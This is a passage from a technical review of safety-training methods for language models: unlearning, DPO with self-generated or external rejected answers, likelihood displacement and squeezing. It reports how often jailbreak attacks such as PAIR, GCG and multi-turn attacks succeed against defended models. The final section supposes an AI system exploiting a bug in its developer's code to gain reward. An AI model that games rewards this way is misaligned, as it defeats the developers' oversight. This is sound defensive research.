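Here $N$ is the number of requests, $i$ is an original version, $a$ is one of its altered versions, and $d$ is the distance between the hidden states before and after training. The minimum corresponds to the altered version that training affected least, so a score of 1 would mean that the effect carried over fully even in the worst case. Circuit Breaker on Llama 3 8B scored 0.63 with ordinary distance and 0.49 with cosine-based distance, so the effect spreads to text in a different form but is noticeably weaker there.

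### Where the effect runs out

PAIR was the most successful attack on Safe Unlearning, and many of its successes were requests for persuasive writing, such as an article claiming that the death toll of the Armenian genocide was inflated. Unlearning one dishonest article does little to prevent another, because the two can use completely different arguments, whereas two sets of bomb instructions will share most of their steps.

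To find more failures, Zhang and colleagues used GCG to attack Llama 3.1 after Safe Unlearning, with 240 questions from AIR-Bench, a benchmark based on regulations and company policies. Two further kinds of failure stood out, one involving harms that were only implicit, such as sorting people's profiles by nationality, and the other involving harms that depended on context or policy, such as building a chemical sprayer, which is harmless for most purposes. All these failures fit the proposed explanation, since the ripple effect should be weakest where harmful answers have little in common.

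Later evidence also suggests that a long list of harmful answers isn't enough by itself. In *Exclusive Unlearning*, Sasaki, Nakayama and colleagues (2026) applied gradient ascent to 40,000 harmful examples from a public dataset while training four small models on medical instructions. None of the models gave a harmful answer to the plain test questions, but attacks using unfamiliar jailbreak templates succeeded 21–26% of the time on three models and 42% on the fourth, OLMo 2 7B. When OLMo was trained on the medical data alone, the attacks succeeded about 46% of the time, so the harmful examples barely helped it against jailbreaks.

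Sasaki and colleagues used a cruder loss than Safe Unlearning, did not train this baseline on refusals, and relied on a separate check to replace near-random output with a fixed refusal, so their experiment isn't a retest of that method. But it does show that a model can succeed on unseen plain requests and still fail on unseen jailbreaks, even with 400 times as many harmful examples.

### Retests with later attacks

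The closest retest, *JPU* (Wang, Jian and colleagues, 2026), found much smaller benefits. It applied Safe Unlearning and Circuit Breaker to two older Llama chat models and attacked them with 70,000 prompts built with six jailbreak methods.

| Model | Attack success: original / Safe Unlearning / Circuit Breaker | XSTest refusals: original / Safe Unlearning / Circuit Breaker |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 21.2% / 13.5% / 11.2% | 28.8% / 27.8% / 29.8% |
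| Llama 3 8B | 16.4% / 15.7% / 14.8% | 3.2% / 5.4% / 5.6% |

On Llama 3 8B, Safe Unlearning made almost no difference to this mixed set of attacks, although it reduced AutoDAN's success on AdvBench requests from 18.7% to 7.1%. These results differ from the original study's partly because the two studies started with different models. Zhang and colleagues compared their methods with models they had first trained on ordinary conversations, which can weaken existing safety training, whereas Wang and colleagues started with models that already resisted most of the attacks. Wang's team was also promoting a rival method and may not have tuned the older ones as carefully.

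Safe Unlearning also had less effect on over-refusal than in the original study. The rate rose by about two points on Llama 3 8B and fell by one on Llama 2, whereas in the original study it rose by about 26 points on Llama 3.1 and four on Mistral. The jump to 29.6% on Llama 3.1 may therefore be specific to that model or its training settings.

Circuit Breaker resists some attacks better than others. Simko and colleagues attacked it on Llama 3 8B with a stronger version of GCG, which succeeded 13.75% of the time according to HarmBench's judge and 3.75% according to StrongREJECT's. Many of the answers that HarmBench's judge classified as harmful broke down into stuttering. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) reports that attacks in which the conversation gradually becomes harmful succeeded 54.2% of the time, compared with an average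 of 3.8% in earlier work on unseen single-message attacks.

### Foreign answers that the model could predict

The harmful answers were off-policy, but the models did not assign them low probability. Before the models learned to avoid them, the answers to the training requests had a perplexity of 1.80 under Llama 3.1 and 1.96 under Mistral, even though Mistral comes from a different family than the model that wrote them. These answers worked as negative examples across model families, while Red Queen's had worked across different sizes of Llama 3.1.

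The perplexities suggest that a negative example doesn't have to come from the target model, as long as the target could plausibly have produced something similar. However, Zhang and colleagues never trained on answers that were improbable under the target model, so there is no comparison to test this inference.

An answer can have a low average and still open with unlikely words, which could explain why Llama 3.1 declined most of the plain requests. In the few examples with published probabilities, a word in the opening phrase had a probability of 0.23 or 0.35, which is far from negligible. But those examples were illustrations, and the openings of other answers may have been much less likely.

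The study compares six training methods and several target models but only one source of harmful answers. Later work that changes the source also changes other things. Zhao and colleagues, for instance, fine-tuned a copy of the target model to comply with harmful requests and used its answers as negative examples. They combined NPO with refusal training that teaches the model to stop partway through a harmful answer. On Llama 3 8B, this reduced the success rate of prefilling attacks from 54.7% to 5.5%, but that of multi-turn attacks only from 52.1% to 48.9%. Over-refusal hardly changed. Because the refusal training also differed, the results cannot be attributed to the source of the answers.

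*Layer-Level Self-Exposure and Patch* (2025) comes closer to a clean test of authorship by comparing several unlearning datasets, including one written by a model fine-tuned on harmful examples. But the datasets also differ in other ways. For example, one is ten times larger and worded differently. A clean test would keep the requests, refusals, loss and number of examples fixed and change only who wrote the harmful answers. It would also need some answers to which the target model assigns low probability, to separate the effect of authorship from that of probability.

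## The model's own answers compared with other models' answers

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) came fairly close to such a test in *More is Less*. They kept the prompts, the loss and the number of pairs fixed, and changed where the answers came from. However, in several of their comparisons the preferred answer changed along with the rejected one, and this matters a great deal.

Wang and colleagues started with six pretrained models of 7 or 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. Each model first went through SFT on 50,000 general and 50,000 safety examples. They then took 10,000 prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public safety dataset, built seven sets of answer pairs for them, and ran DPO on each set separately.

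For the test, each trained model answered the first 100 requests in AdvBench. GPT-4o graded the answers for harm from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a successful attack. In the table, "own" means the target model wrote the answer, and the last column is the average for all six models.

| Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Who ranked the two | Attack success, Llama 3.1 8B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
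| Own | Own | a reward model | 16% | 14% |
| Pool of six small models | Same pool | a reward model | 26% | 28% |
| Pool of 11 models | Same pool | a reward model | 30% | 22% |
| Original dataset | Original dataset | people | 27% | 26% |
| A larger model | Own | nobody | 50% | 55% |
| GPT-4o | Own | nobody | 56% | 54% |
| Original dataset | Own | nobody | 64% | 57% |

All six models had the lowest attack success rate when trained on pairs of their own answers. These pairs again did best when Wang and colleagues used 10,000 prompts from Anthropic's attack dialogues. Using GPT-4o's answers as the preferred ones made Llama 3.1 more than three times as likely to give a fully harmful answer.

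"Human-labelled" is a slightly misleading name for the original pairs, because people ranked the answers but models related to Alpaca wrote them. The target models had also trained on examples from the same dataset during SFT, so these answers may have been closer to their own outputs than GPT-4o's answers were.

Even with only 100 test requests, the 40-point gap between the model's own pairs and the GPT-4o pairs is far too large to be noise. A 10-point gap on a single model could be noise, but the model's own pairs did better than both pools on every model.

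A simpler measure, which counts any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a successful attack, ranks the sets differently. By that measure, the pool of 11 models did better than the model's own pairs on five of the six models and tied on Llama 3.1. The two measures differed most on one version of Mistral 7B. After that model was trained on its own pairs, 68% of its answers contained no stock refusal phrase, but GPT-4o gave only 3% of them the top grade for harm, and the average grade was 1.3. The model had apparently learned to avoid harm without using the usual phrases. GPT-4o's grades are probably the better guide, but they come from one judge and cover only 100 answers.

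### Pairs that are too easy to tell apart

Wang and colleagues think the mixed pairs failed because the model could distinguish the preferred answers from the rejected ones without learning anything about safety. When GPT-4o wrote one answer and the target model wrote the other, the DPO loss dropped almost to zero within the first few steps. When the target model wrote both answers, the loss fell slowly and stayed fairly high.

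This could happen because DPO gives a pair less weight as the gap between the two answers widens, regardless of the cause. Suppose the model learns to imitate GPT-4o's style, and every token of a 200-token preferred answer becomes 28% more likely while the rejected answer's probability stays the same. The gap in log-probability is then about 49. With $\beta = 0.1$, the setting in these experiments, the pair's weight falls from half of its maximum to less than 1% of it. A slight change of style throughout the answer can therefore remove nearly all of the pair's training signal.

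Wang and colleagues measured how different the answers were by training a linear classifier to tell preferred answers from rejected ones. Such a classifier uses a weighted sum of the text's features, so it can detect simple cues but not complicated ones. It separated the GPT-4o pairs almost perfectly, but its scores for preferred and rejected answers overlapped much more in the model's own pairs.

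Across all the models and datasets, attack success was lowest when the classifier was moderately good at telling safe answers from unsafe ones. Models seemed to learn superficial cues from very easy pairs. Results were also worse with pairs that the classifier could hardly separate, perhaps because the two answers barely differed in safety or because some answers were mislabeled.

This result is suggestive, but it doesn't show which kind of difference the classifier detected. A classifier could also easily tell a refusal from bomb instructions, and a safety dataset should contain that difference.

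Wang and colleagues tried to find the superficial cue by removing three candidates, one at a time, from the set that paired the dataset's preferred answers with the model's own rejected ones. The model trained on the original set had an attack success rate of 51%.

- **Length.** The model's own answers were much longer than the dataset's. Matching the average lengths gave 49%.
- **Format.** The model's own answers contained debris such as "User:" and stray list markers. Removing it gave 60%.
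- **Relevance.** GPT-4 graded how well each answer addressed the prompt. Keeping only pairs with equal grades gave 53%.

None of these changes helped, and with 100 test requests, none of their effects was clearly larger than noise. Each experiment left the other differences in place, so the model may have used another cue. Or stylistic cues may not have been the main problem.

### Nobody checked the worst pairs

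In both the best set and the three worst ones, the rejected answer was always the target model's own, so on-policy negative examples can't explain the difference between them. The table therefore doesn't show that models should learn from their own failures.

In one comparison in the table, rejected answers from the model itself even led to worse safety than those from the dataset. In both the original pairs and the worst set, the preferred answer was the one people had chosen in the dataset, so only the source of the rejected answer differed. When the model's own answer replaced the dataset's rejected answer, attack success rose from 27% to 64% on Llama 3.1 and by at least 27 points on every other model.

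That could be because the two answers no longer resembled each other. It could also be because nobody checked that the model's own answer was worse than the preferred one, as people had done for the original rejected answer. These models had just been through safety training, so some of their answers were presumably refusals. If a model declines to forge a doctor's note and the dataset's preferred answer is a vague but usable note, DPO will train the model to write the note.

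A reward model ranked the answers in the model's own pairs and in both pools, so the fairest comparison is between these three sets. The advantage of the model's own pairs is much smaller in this comparison (14% on average, against 22% and 28% for the pools). Wang and colleagues also describe a version of the GPT-4o pairs checked with a reward model, but the full table of safety results doesn't include it.

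Earlier experiments suggest that the missing check is important. Egida, and Red Queen when training the 70B Llama model, also paired other models' safe answers with rejected answers from the target model, as in Wang and colleagues' worst sets. Attack success fell in both cases but, unlike the worst sets, both used rejected answers that had been selected because they were harmful.

So safety training can work despite a stylistic mismatch, though the mismatch may make it less efficient. A dataset with both a mismatch and unreliable labels could be worse than one with either problem alone.

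The study's safety table gives no attack success rate from before DPO, so it's unclear whether the GPT-4o pairs made the models less safe or just failed to make them safer. The results are also weak evidence about jailbreaks, because AdvBench consists of plain harmful requests.

### When both answers are refusals

Training a model on its own answers can also make it less safe. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, tried to make two chat models refuse more often by using DPO on the models' own answers, but the models refused less often.

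Llama 3 8B Instruct and Gemma 2B IT each answered unsafe prompts from SORRY-Bench, giving two answers per prompt. A judge model labelled every answer as a refusal or not. If only one of a model's two answers to a prompt was a refusal, the refusal became the preferred answer. If both were refusals or neither was, a general-purpose reward model picked the better one.

Both models already refused most of these requests, so in more than 70% of the pairs both answers were refusals. After DPO, Llama's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma's from 80.5% to 54.8%. Refusals fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts. The training data contained only unsafe prompts, so the drop did not come from the models learning to be more helpful at the expense of safety.

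When both answers in a pair are refusals, training is meant to make one more likely and the other less likely. Training against the rejected refusal doesn't by itself explain why the chosen one also lost probability, or why harmful answers gained it. Breaking ties at random gave similar results, so the way the reward model ranked refusals wasn't the cause.

Razin and colleagues attribute the fall to likelihood displacement, in which DPO widens the gap between the two answers' probabilities while making both answers less likely. The lost probability goes to other answers, which is harmless if they mean much the same as the preferred one. Here it often went to answers that complied with the request.

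The effect is easiest to see in one-word answers. Razin and colleagues gave small models a single statement and trained them to say whether they agreed. When they trained OLMo 1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the average probability of "No" over ten runs fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that gained the most probability. When they trained Llama 3 8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" also fell, from 0.99 to 0.03, but the lost probability went to harmless variants such as lowercase "yes".

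### Why "Yes" gains from "No" and "Never"

A language model represents each possible next token $z$ by a list of numbers, its output vector $W_z$. A token becomes likelier the better its vector lines up with the model's current hidden state. For a pair of one-token answers, Razin and colleagues show that every other token's log-probability changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log \pi_\theta(z \mid x) = c\,\langle W_z,\; W_{y_w} - W_{y_l}\rangle + b$$

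where $t$ is training time, $c$ is positive, $b$ is the same for all these tokens, and the angle brackets denote an inner product, which is large when two vectors point in similar directions. The tokens that gain most are those that line up with the difference between the preferred and rejected tokens. They needn't resemble the preferred token itself.

Suppose, for example, that two numbers describe each word, one for agreement and one for emphasis. Let "No" be $(-2, 0)$, "Never" $(-3, 2)$ and "Yes" $(2, 0)$. Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives $(1, -2)$. The first number is positive because "Never" expresses stronger disagreement than "No", so moving away from "Never" means moving towards agreement. The inner product of this difference is 2 with "Yes" and $-2$ with "No". This part of the update therefore favours "Yes" over "No", even though "Yes" is not in the training pair.

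Something similar can happen with real output vectors, which have thousands of coordinates. In Gemma 2B, the difference between "No" and "Never" had a component of length 0.16 along the direction of "No" and a perpendicular component of length 3.14, so almost none of the update pointed towards the word it was supposed to encourage.

Longer answers add a second influence, the hidden states that the model computes while reading each answer. Let $H_w$ be the sum of these hidden states over all token positions in the preferred answer, and $H_l$ the same sum for the rejected one. Razin and colleagues define the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score as

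$$\text{CHES}(y_w, y_l) = \langle H_w, H_l \rangle - \lVert H_w \rVert^2$$

The score is zero if the two sums are identical and $-\lVert H_w \rVert^2$ if they are at right angles. A higher score means the target model represents the two answers more similarly, and the theory predicts that the preferred answer will then lose more probability. Because the score depends on the target model, the same pair can be safe for one model and risky for another.

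The derivation simplifies by treating hidden states as free parameters and considering only the immediate effect of an update, but the score still worked well in practice. Razin and colleagues ranked the pairs in a general preference dataset by CHES score, picked groups of 512 at five points in the ranking, and trained on each group separately. Preferred answers lost more probability in groups with higher scores and gained probability in the lowest-scoring groups. Earlier researchers had suggested counting the edits needed to turn one answer into the other, but that count didn't predict the loss.

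### Removing the pairs that cause the fall

In the refusal experiment, Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest CHES scores, corrected for answer length. Training on these pairs raised the refusal rate instead of lowering it. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, but training on larger shares lowered the refusal rate again.

The lowest-scoring pairs tended to have one refusal and one harmful answer. Pairs of two refusals or two harmful answers scored higher, and training on either kind alone lowered the refusal rate. A much cruder filter that drops every pair with two answers of the same type would probably give part of the benefit without computing hidden states.

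Two other remedies also kept the probability of the preferred answers from falling. The first added an SFT term that directly raises this probability, though it increased refusals less than filtering did. The second replaced the model's own answers with SORRY-Bench's human-labelled collection, which came from a variety of models, some with safety training and some without. With this collection, the probability of the preferred answers rose.

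In this experiment, other models' answers worked better than the target model's own. This seems to contradict Wang and colleagues, but the other models' answers came with human labels and clear differences in safety, while most pairs of the model's own answers had no clear difference in safety. Razin and colleagues measured how often the model refused unsafe requests, but not how often it refused harmless ones, and they don't claim that DPO always causes this kind of damage.

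### Too different or too alike

Wang and colleagues' mixed pairs may have been too different, and most of Razin and colleagues' pairs were too alike. Wang and colleagues used a classifier to detect differences that recur across the whole dataset, such as GPT-4o's style in every preferred answer, whereas CHES compares the two answers within a single pair. A dataset could therefore have both problems, for example if every pair consisted of two refusals by different models.

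For the doctor's note request, a good pair might be the model's own refusal and its own forged note. The two would be similar in style and vocabulary and differ mainly in whether the model wrote the note. Diao and colleagues used such pairs in SEAS, where a single round of DPO made the target model much safer.

A model's own answers can supply pairs of a refusal and a compliant answer only if the model sometimes refuses a request and sometimes complies. Sampling a model that nearly always refuses mostly gives pairs of refusals. If the model nearly always complies, the refusals have to come from elsewhere, or from the model itself under a special instruction. Wang and colleagues started with models that had only had SFT, sampled several answers per prompt, and used a reward model to choose the best and the worst. Razin and colleagues started with finished chat models and sampled only two answers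 per prompt. These differences may explain why training on the model's own answers worked in one study and backfired in the other.

Tajwar and colleagues saw a similar contrast outside safety. When a small Pythia model trained with DPO on pairs from a single model, both the preferred and rejected answers became less likely. When Mistral 7B trained on pairs from models of different abilities, such as GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the preferred answer became more likely and the rejected one less likely. They suggest that the answers in the second dataset differed more in meaning and that the larger model had more capacity to treat them differently. Dataset size also mattered in a toy problem, where the preferred answers became more likely with few prompts and less likely with many.

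Plain SFT on the preferred answers had a different drawback. It also raised the probability of the rejected answers, even though the model wasn't trained on them. This may happen less with a refusal and a harmful answer, because the two answers in a general preference pair often have a lot in common. The increase still helps explain why a negative gradient can be useful.

### Fresh samples

Wang et al. and Razin et al. each sampled the model's answers once and then trained on that fixed set, so the pairs were fully on-policy only at the start of training.

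Tajwar and colleagues tested the effect of keeping samples fresh by varying how many they collected before each round of updates. They trained language models on artificial goals, such as writing the shortest possible answer. Smaller, more frequent batches led to faster progress. But when the goal was an answer of about average length, which the starting model already produced, the freshness of the samples hardly mattered.

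A version of DPO that kept sampling new pairs of answers and ranking them with a reward model also beat ordinary DPO on the harder length goals. The new samples reflect the model's current behavior, and the negative gradient quickly moves probability away from the bad ones.

If this carries over to safety, fresh samples should matter most for models that rarely refuse. Evidence from safety training is mixed. SEAS worked better when training was done in stages than with all the data at once. But *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) reports that when an attacker and a defender were trained against each other, including off-policy samples made training considerably more stable than using only on-policy ones.

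### Harmless requests

Neither Wang and colleagues nor Razin and colleagues tested over-refusal, so the model with the lowest attack success rate could also be the one that refuses the most harmless requests. Wang and colleagues found that the source of the pairs made little difference to scores on five tests of knowledge and reasoning, but those models were trained on general prompts, not on the safety data.

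In *Suan*, Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026) ran DPO on PKU-SafeRLHF's own preference pairs, starting from eight families of pretrained models. The models became much safer, but they also refused more harmless requests and wrote worse answers in general. The probability they assigned to the preferred answers fell during training.

Their remedy is to change the loss. The weight on each pair becomes

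$$\omega = \sigma\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)} - \tau\right)$$

where $\tau$ is a positive constant, set to 1 in the main experiments. Unlike DPO's weight, this one depends on how likely the two answers are now. If a refusal is already 100 times likelier than the harmful answer, $\omega$ is about 0.004, so the pair has almost no effect. DPO would start the same pair at half of its maximum weight. This also limits the push against answers that are already unlikely, which is what sets off the squeezing effect. A second term penalises changes in either answer's probability, in whichever direction.

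Cherednichenko and Klypa report that this came close to DPO's safety without the extra refusals. They tuned their own method but used published defaults for the others, so the comparison probably favours their method somewhat. Other researchers are also trying to stop the preferred answer from losing probability. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) changes the penalty that keeps the model close to the reference, and *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) favours model updates that both raise the preferred answer's probability and lower the rejected one's.

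The source of the refusals may also matter. *Index SLM Technical Report* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared two sources while training a 1.9-billion-parameter chat model at the Chinese video company Bilibili. The rejected answer was always the model's own, and the preferred answer was a refusal written either by a person or by the model when a system prompt told it to refuse.

The human refusals had high perplexity under the model. Training on them made the model refuse too often and lose other abilities, whereas training on its own refusals had neither effect. Li and colleagues state this without giving refusal rates, so the size of the difference is unknown.

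Li and colleagues' result fits the idea that a mismatch within the pair is harmful, but their pairs made the model too quick to refuse, while Wang and colleagues' mismatched pairs left models too willing to help. This makes sense if the model mostly learns to imitate whatever the other models' answers have in common. In Li and colleagues' data, those answers were all refusals. The preferred answers in Wang and colleagues' mixed sets probably varied more, because nobody had selected them for refusing.

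### A perfect training score and no refusals

DPO on the model's own answers can also have no visible effect. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (Menezes, Cardoso and Porto, 2026) describes three failed attempts to make a small Brazilian Portuguese model refuse harmful requests, two with the first generation of the model and one with the second.

The most informative attempt used pairs that the first-generation model had generated itself, with a refusal as the preferred answer and a harmful answer as the rejected one. After training, the preferred answer had become more likely relative to the rejected one in nearly every training pair. Yet the model refused none of 16 held-out harmful requests and none of the four training prompts that the team checked, so poor generalisation doesn't fully explain the failure.

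The training figures help to explain this. DPO's usual accuracy score counts how often the preferred answer has gained more log-probability than the rejected one since training began, but it doesn't measure whether the preferred answer is now more likely. The refusals' average gain, measured as $\beta$ times the change in log-probability, was 0.85. With $\beta = 0.1$, a typical refusal became about 5,000 times more likely. The gap between refusals and harmful answers grew by 1.03 on the same measure, so a typical harmful answer became only about six times less likely.

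A refusal of 30 tokens might have a probability of one in a trillion or less before training, so even after a five-thousand-fold gain it would almost never appear. Much of the gain could also come from later tokens. If the first few words of a refusal remain unlikely, the model rarely reaches the tokens that training made more likely. Menezes and colleagues similarly conclude that DPO's training score describes two fixed answers, not how the model begins a new one.

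The refusals became more likely, so this was not likelihood displacement. The result also doesn't show that on-policy pairs are useless, because the run lasted only 153 steps, on a model that almost always complied. With only 16 test requests, even a true refusal rate of 17% would produce no refusals about one time in 20.

Off-policy pairs did no better. In the first generation, pairs from a public Portuguese dataset over-trained the model without making it safer. For the second generation, the team tried about 28,400 harmless and harmful pairs from other sources and again saw no real change in safety.

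Plain SFT on refusals worked after all three attempts had failed. The final model gave safe answers to 97.2% of 218 held-out harmful requests, up from about 1–3% before this training, and refused 9.2% of 184 harmless ones. SFT directly raises the probability of the refusal's first words and keeps doing so until the model produces them.

The over-refusal rate depended heavily on the rest of the data. In an earlier version, general examples made up 10.6% of the mixture, and the model refused half of 34 harmless test requests. Raising their share to 48.7% cut the refusal rate to 23.5%. Adding more examples of helpful answers, including answers to people in a crisis, lowered it to 11.8%.

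## Training against behaviour the model was never likely to show

DPO and NPO put considerable weight on lowering the probability of a rejected answer, even if the target model would almost never have given it. Such examples are easy to collect, since any harmful text from a person or another model will do, but training on them can do harm. Lowering the probability of one answer changes the probabilities of all the others, and if the answer was already unlikely, those changes can go in the wrong direction.

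### One step on four replies

A language model computes a score $z_k$, called a logit, for every possible next token. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Each probability depends on all the logits. Differentiating $\log p_y$, the log-probability of one token $y$, gives

$$\frac{\partial \log p_y}{\partial z_y} = 1 - p_y \qquad\qquad \frac{\partial \log p_y}{\partial z_k} = -p_k \quad (k \neq y)$$

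A step of size 1 that reduces $\log p_y$ therefore lowers $y$'s logit by $1-p_y$ and raises the logit of every other token $k$ by $p_k$. The more likely token $k$ already is, the more its logit rises.

Suppose a user asks for the forged doctor's note and the model has four possible replies, each treated as a single token. It complies with probability 0.70, refuses with probability 0.25 and evades the question with probability 0.049. With probability 0.001 it says something outlandish, such as a threat against the user's boss. The table shows the effect of one training step against the outlandish reply and, separately, of one step against compliance.

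| Reply | Before | After pushing down the outlandish reply | After pushing down compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance | 0.700 | 0.791 | 0.581 |
| Refusal | 0.250 | 0.180 | 0.360 |
| Evasion | 0.049 | 0.029 | 0.058 |
| Outlandish reply | 0.001 | 0.0002 | 0.0011 |

Training against the threat made the model more likely to forge the note. That outlandish reply started with a probability of only 0.001, so nearly all of the 0.091 that compliance gained came from refusal and evasion. The logits for refusal and evasion also rose, but by less than the logit for compliance, so their probabilities fell.

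For very small steps, another reply $k$ gains probability only if

$$p_k > \sum_j p_j^2 - p_y$$

When $y$ is the outlandish reply, the right-hand side is 0.554, and only compliance, at 0.700, is above it. When $y$ is compliance, the right-hand side is negative, so every other reply gains. A step of size 1 is far larger than a real training update. A step of 0.01 against the outlandish reply would raise compliance only from 0.700 to 0.701, but training takes many steps.

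The reply that gains probability is the one that was most likely to begin with. If the model had refused with probability 0.70 and complied with probability 0.25, the same push against the outlandish reply would have raised the probability of refusal to 0.79. The effect is therefore most worrying for prompts on which the model still usually misbehaves.

Ren and Sutherland (2024) named this the squeezing effect in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*. They proved that, in a simple softmax classifier, the label being pushed down always loses probability and the most likely of the other labels always gains. They also found that squeezing tends to be worse when probability is already concentrated on a few labels and when the label being pushed down is very unlikely.

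In one simulation with 50 labels, pushing down the most likely label moved its probability to the other likely ones. Pushing down a label with a probability of about one in 100,000 instead raised the probability of the most likely label and lowered that of all the others, including those that had been fairly likely.

### Squeezing in language models

Ren and Sutherland looked for the same pattern in DPO. They trained small Pythia and Qwen models on 5,000 pairs from Anthropic's human-collected dialogues and, separately, on a general preference dataset. For 500 of the prompts, they tracked the preferred and rejected answers, ChatGPT's rephrasings of both, and unrelated text.

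All the tracked answers eventually lost probability, including the preferred ones. To find out where that probability had gone, Ren and Sutherland followed the text of each preferred answer and added up the log-probability of the model's top choice at every position. In their main example, this total rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. The rise shows that the model's predictions had become much more concentrated, though the total isn't the probability of an answer the model would write. A model in this state can get stuck repeating phrases.

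Their next experiment is better evidence that unlikely rejected answers were part of the cause. Before DPO, they ran SFT on both the preferred and the rejected answers, which made the rejected answers more likely. DPO then caused less squeezing. They also compared this model's answers with those of a model whose SFT used only the preferred answers. Before DPO, the model trained on both was slightly worse, winning about 47% of comparisons. After four passes of DPO, it won 69% with GPT-3.5 as the judge and 60% with Claude 3 Haiku.

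In safety training, this remedy would mean first teaching the model to write harmful answers. That is hard to recommend, especially because the comparison measured general answer quality rather than refusals.

Squeezing can also occur when all the rejected answers are on-policy. In *SPS*, Huo, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. With more training, the chance of at least one correct solution in 128 attempts did not steadily improve. They attribute this to squeezing, because some of the wrong solutions a model samples are individually very unlikely. Their evidence is mostly theoretical, and other researchers describe the same loss of variety without attributing it to squeezing.

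### What a preferred answer changes

The four-reply example only pushed a reply down, as in NPO. A DPO pair also pushes the preferred answer up. Ren and Sutherland note that the side effects of the two pushes cancel when both apply at the same point in the text. This happens at the first token, where both answers follow the same prompt. The preferred token's logit then rises by 1, the rejected token's falls by 1, and the others don't change.

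Starting from the same probabilities as before, one step has these results:

| Training signal | Refusal | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal pushed up, nothing pushed down (as in SFT) | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Refusal preferred, compliance rejected | 0.69 | 0.26 |
| Refusal preferred, outlandish reply rejected | 0.48 | 0.49 |

Adding a negative example to training on a refusal helps if the model was likely to produce that example, but an unlikely one gives worse results than training on the refusal alone. In plain SFT, making the refusal more likely also lowers the logit of compliance, and training against an unlikely reply cancels that benefit.

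After the first token, the text before each position differs between the two answers, so the pushes no longer cancel exactly. Squeezing can then occur at each later position in the rejected answer. If the rejected answer starts with a threat, for example, training may strengthen whatever the model was already most likely to write after that opening.

### Similar answers move together

The example also treats the four replies as unrelated, apart from having to share the same total probability. In a real network, different answers depend on many of the same weights. Ren and Sutherland describe the effect of one training example on another with a product of three terms:

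$$\Delta \log \pi(y \mid x_o) \approx -\eta\;\mathcal{A}(x_o)\;\mathcal{K}(x_o, x_u)\;\mathcal{G}(x_u, y_u)$$

Here $x_u$ is the text used in training, $y_u$ is the answer trained on, $x_o$ is the text where the effect is measured, and $\eta$ is the step size. $\mathcal{G}$ is the gradient of the training example's loss with respect to the logits, $\mathcal{K}$ measures how similarly the network treats the two texts, and $\mathcal{A}$ accounts for the softmax.

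Because of $\mathcal{K}$, training against one forged note also makes similar notes less likely. In the DPO experiments, rephrasings of rejected answers lost probability faster than rephrasings of preferred answers, although neither appeared in training. Unlearning one kind of harmful answer can also spread to another, which fits this pattern. If an outlandish reply is similar enough to ordinary compliance, training against it could reduce compliance after all. Similarity can also do damage in likelihood displacement, where the preferred answer loses probability along with a rejected answer that resembles it.

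A network may treat answers as similar for reasons that have little to do with their meaning. When Ren and Sutherland trained models on various types of answer with SFT, the models treated all of ChatGPT's answers as very similar, even when their content was quite different. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this is because ChatGPT's answers share characteristic words and phrases. Negative examples written by one other model could therefore train the target partly against the other model's style.

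### Weakening the push on unlikely answers

A more direct remedy is to stop lowering an answer's probability once the answer has become unlikely. Unlikelihood training already does this, so applying it to the outlandish reply in the four-reply example would have changed very little.

Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, add a similar safeguard to DPO. They multiply the rejected answer's term in the loss by

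$$g = \sigma\big(\alpha\,(s - \tau)\big)$$

where $s$ is the typical probability of a token in the rejected answer, or one divided by the answer's perplexity. In their main version, $\alpha = 50$ and $\tau = 0.10$. A rejected answer with a perplexity of 2 keeps practically its full weight, one with a perplexity of 10 keeps half, and one with a perplexity of 100 keeps about 1%. A second version looks at the answer's least likely tokens, since a few of these can be hidden by a high average.

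The table shows the average changes in log-probability for Pythia 410M, trained on Anthropic's dialogues. "Extended SFT" is Ren and Sutherland's remedy.

| Method | Preferred answers | Unrelated answers | Gap between preferred and rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −11.90 | −27.55 | +14.45 |
| Extended SFT, then DPO | −12.20 | −20.27 | +8.86 |
| Gated DPO | +1.17 | −1.42 | +8.48 |

Gating stopped the probability of the preferred answers from falling and nearly did the same for the unrelated answers. Extended SFT helped only with the unrelated answers. Gated DPO also raised the probability of the preferred answers in all eight combinations of model and dataset that Mouiche and Bahi tested.

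The need for it varied a lot between models, though. On the same dialogues, plain DPO lowered the log-probability of the preferred answers by 6.24 on Qwen1.5 7B but by only 0.06 on LLaMA 7B. DPO therefore doesn't inevitably cause squeezing, and model size doesn't determine how severe it is.

Mouiche and Bahi leave the trade-off between safety and helpfulness to future work. Their evidence on actual answers comes from 30 prompts, on which AI judges preferred the gated models 52–69% of the time. Gating also weakens the push against rejected answers, whose log-probability fell by 7.3 instead of 26.4, and this could make safety training less effective. In experiments by Zhang, Yang and colleagues, Llama 3.1 was much easier to attack when DPO stopped pushing early than when it kept going.

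The harmful answers in that study started with low perplexity, so this kind of gate would have kept them at nearly full weight until training had made them much less likely.

### Can a negative example teach what it forbids?

A second risk arises when the rejected text contains information the model didn't have. Suppose an AI system finds a bug in its developer's code and exploits it to get a higher reward. The developer might train against this by giving the example the lowest possible reward. Roger (2023), in *Large Language Models Sometimes Generate Purely Negatively-Reinforced Text*, asked whether the model might memorise the bug to avoid it, then use that knowledge elsewhere.

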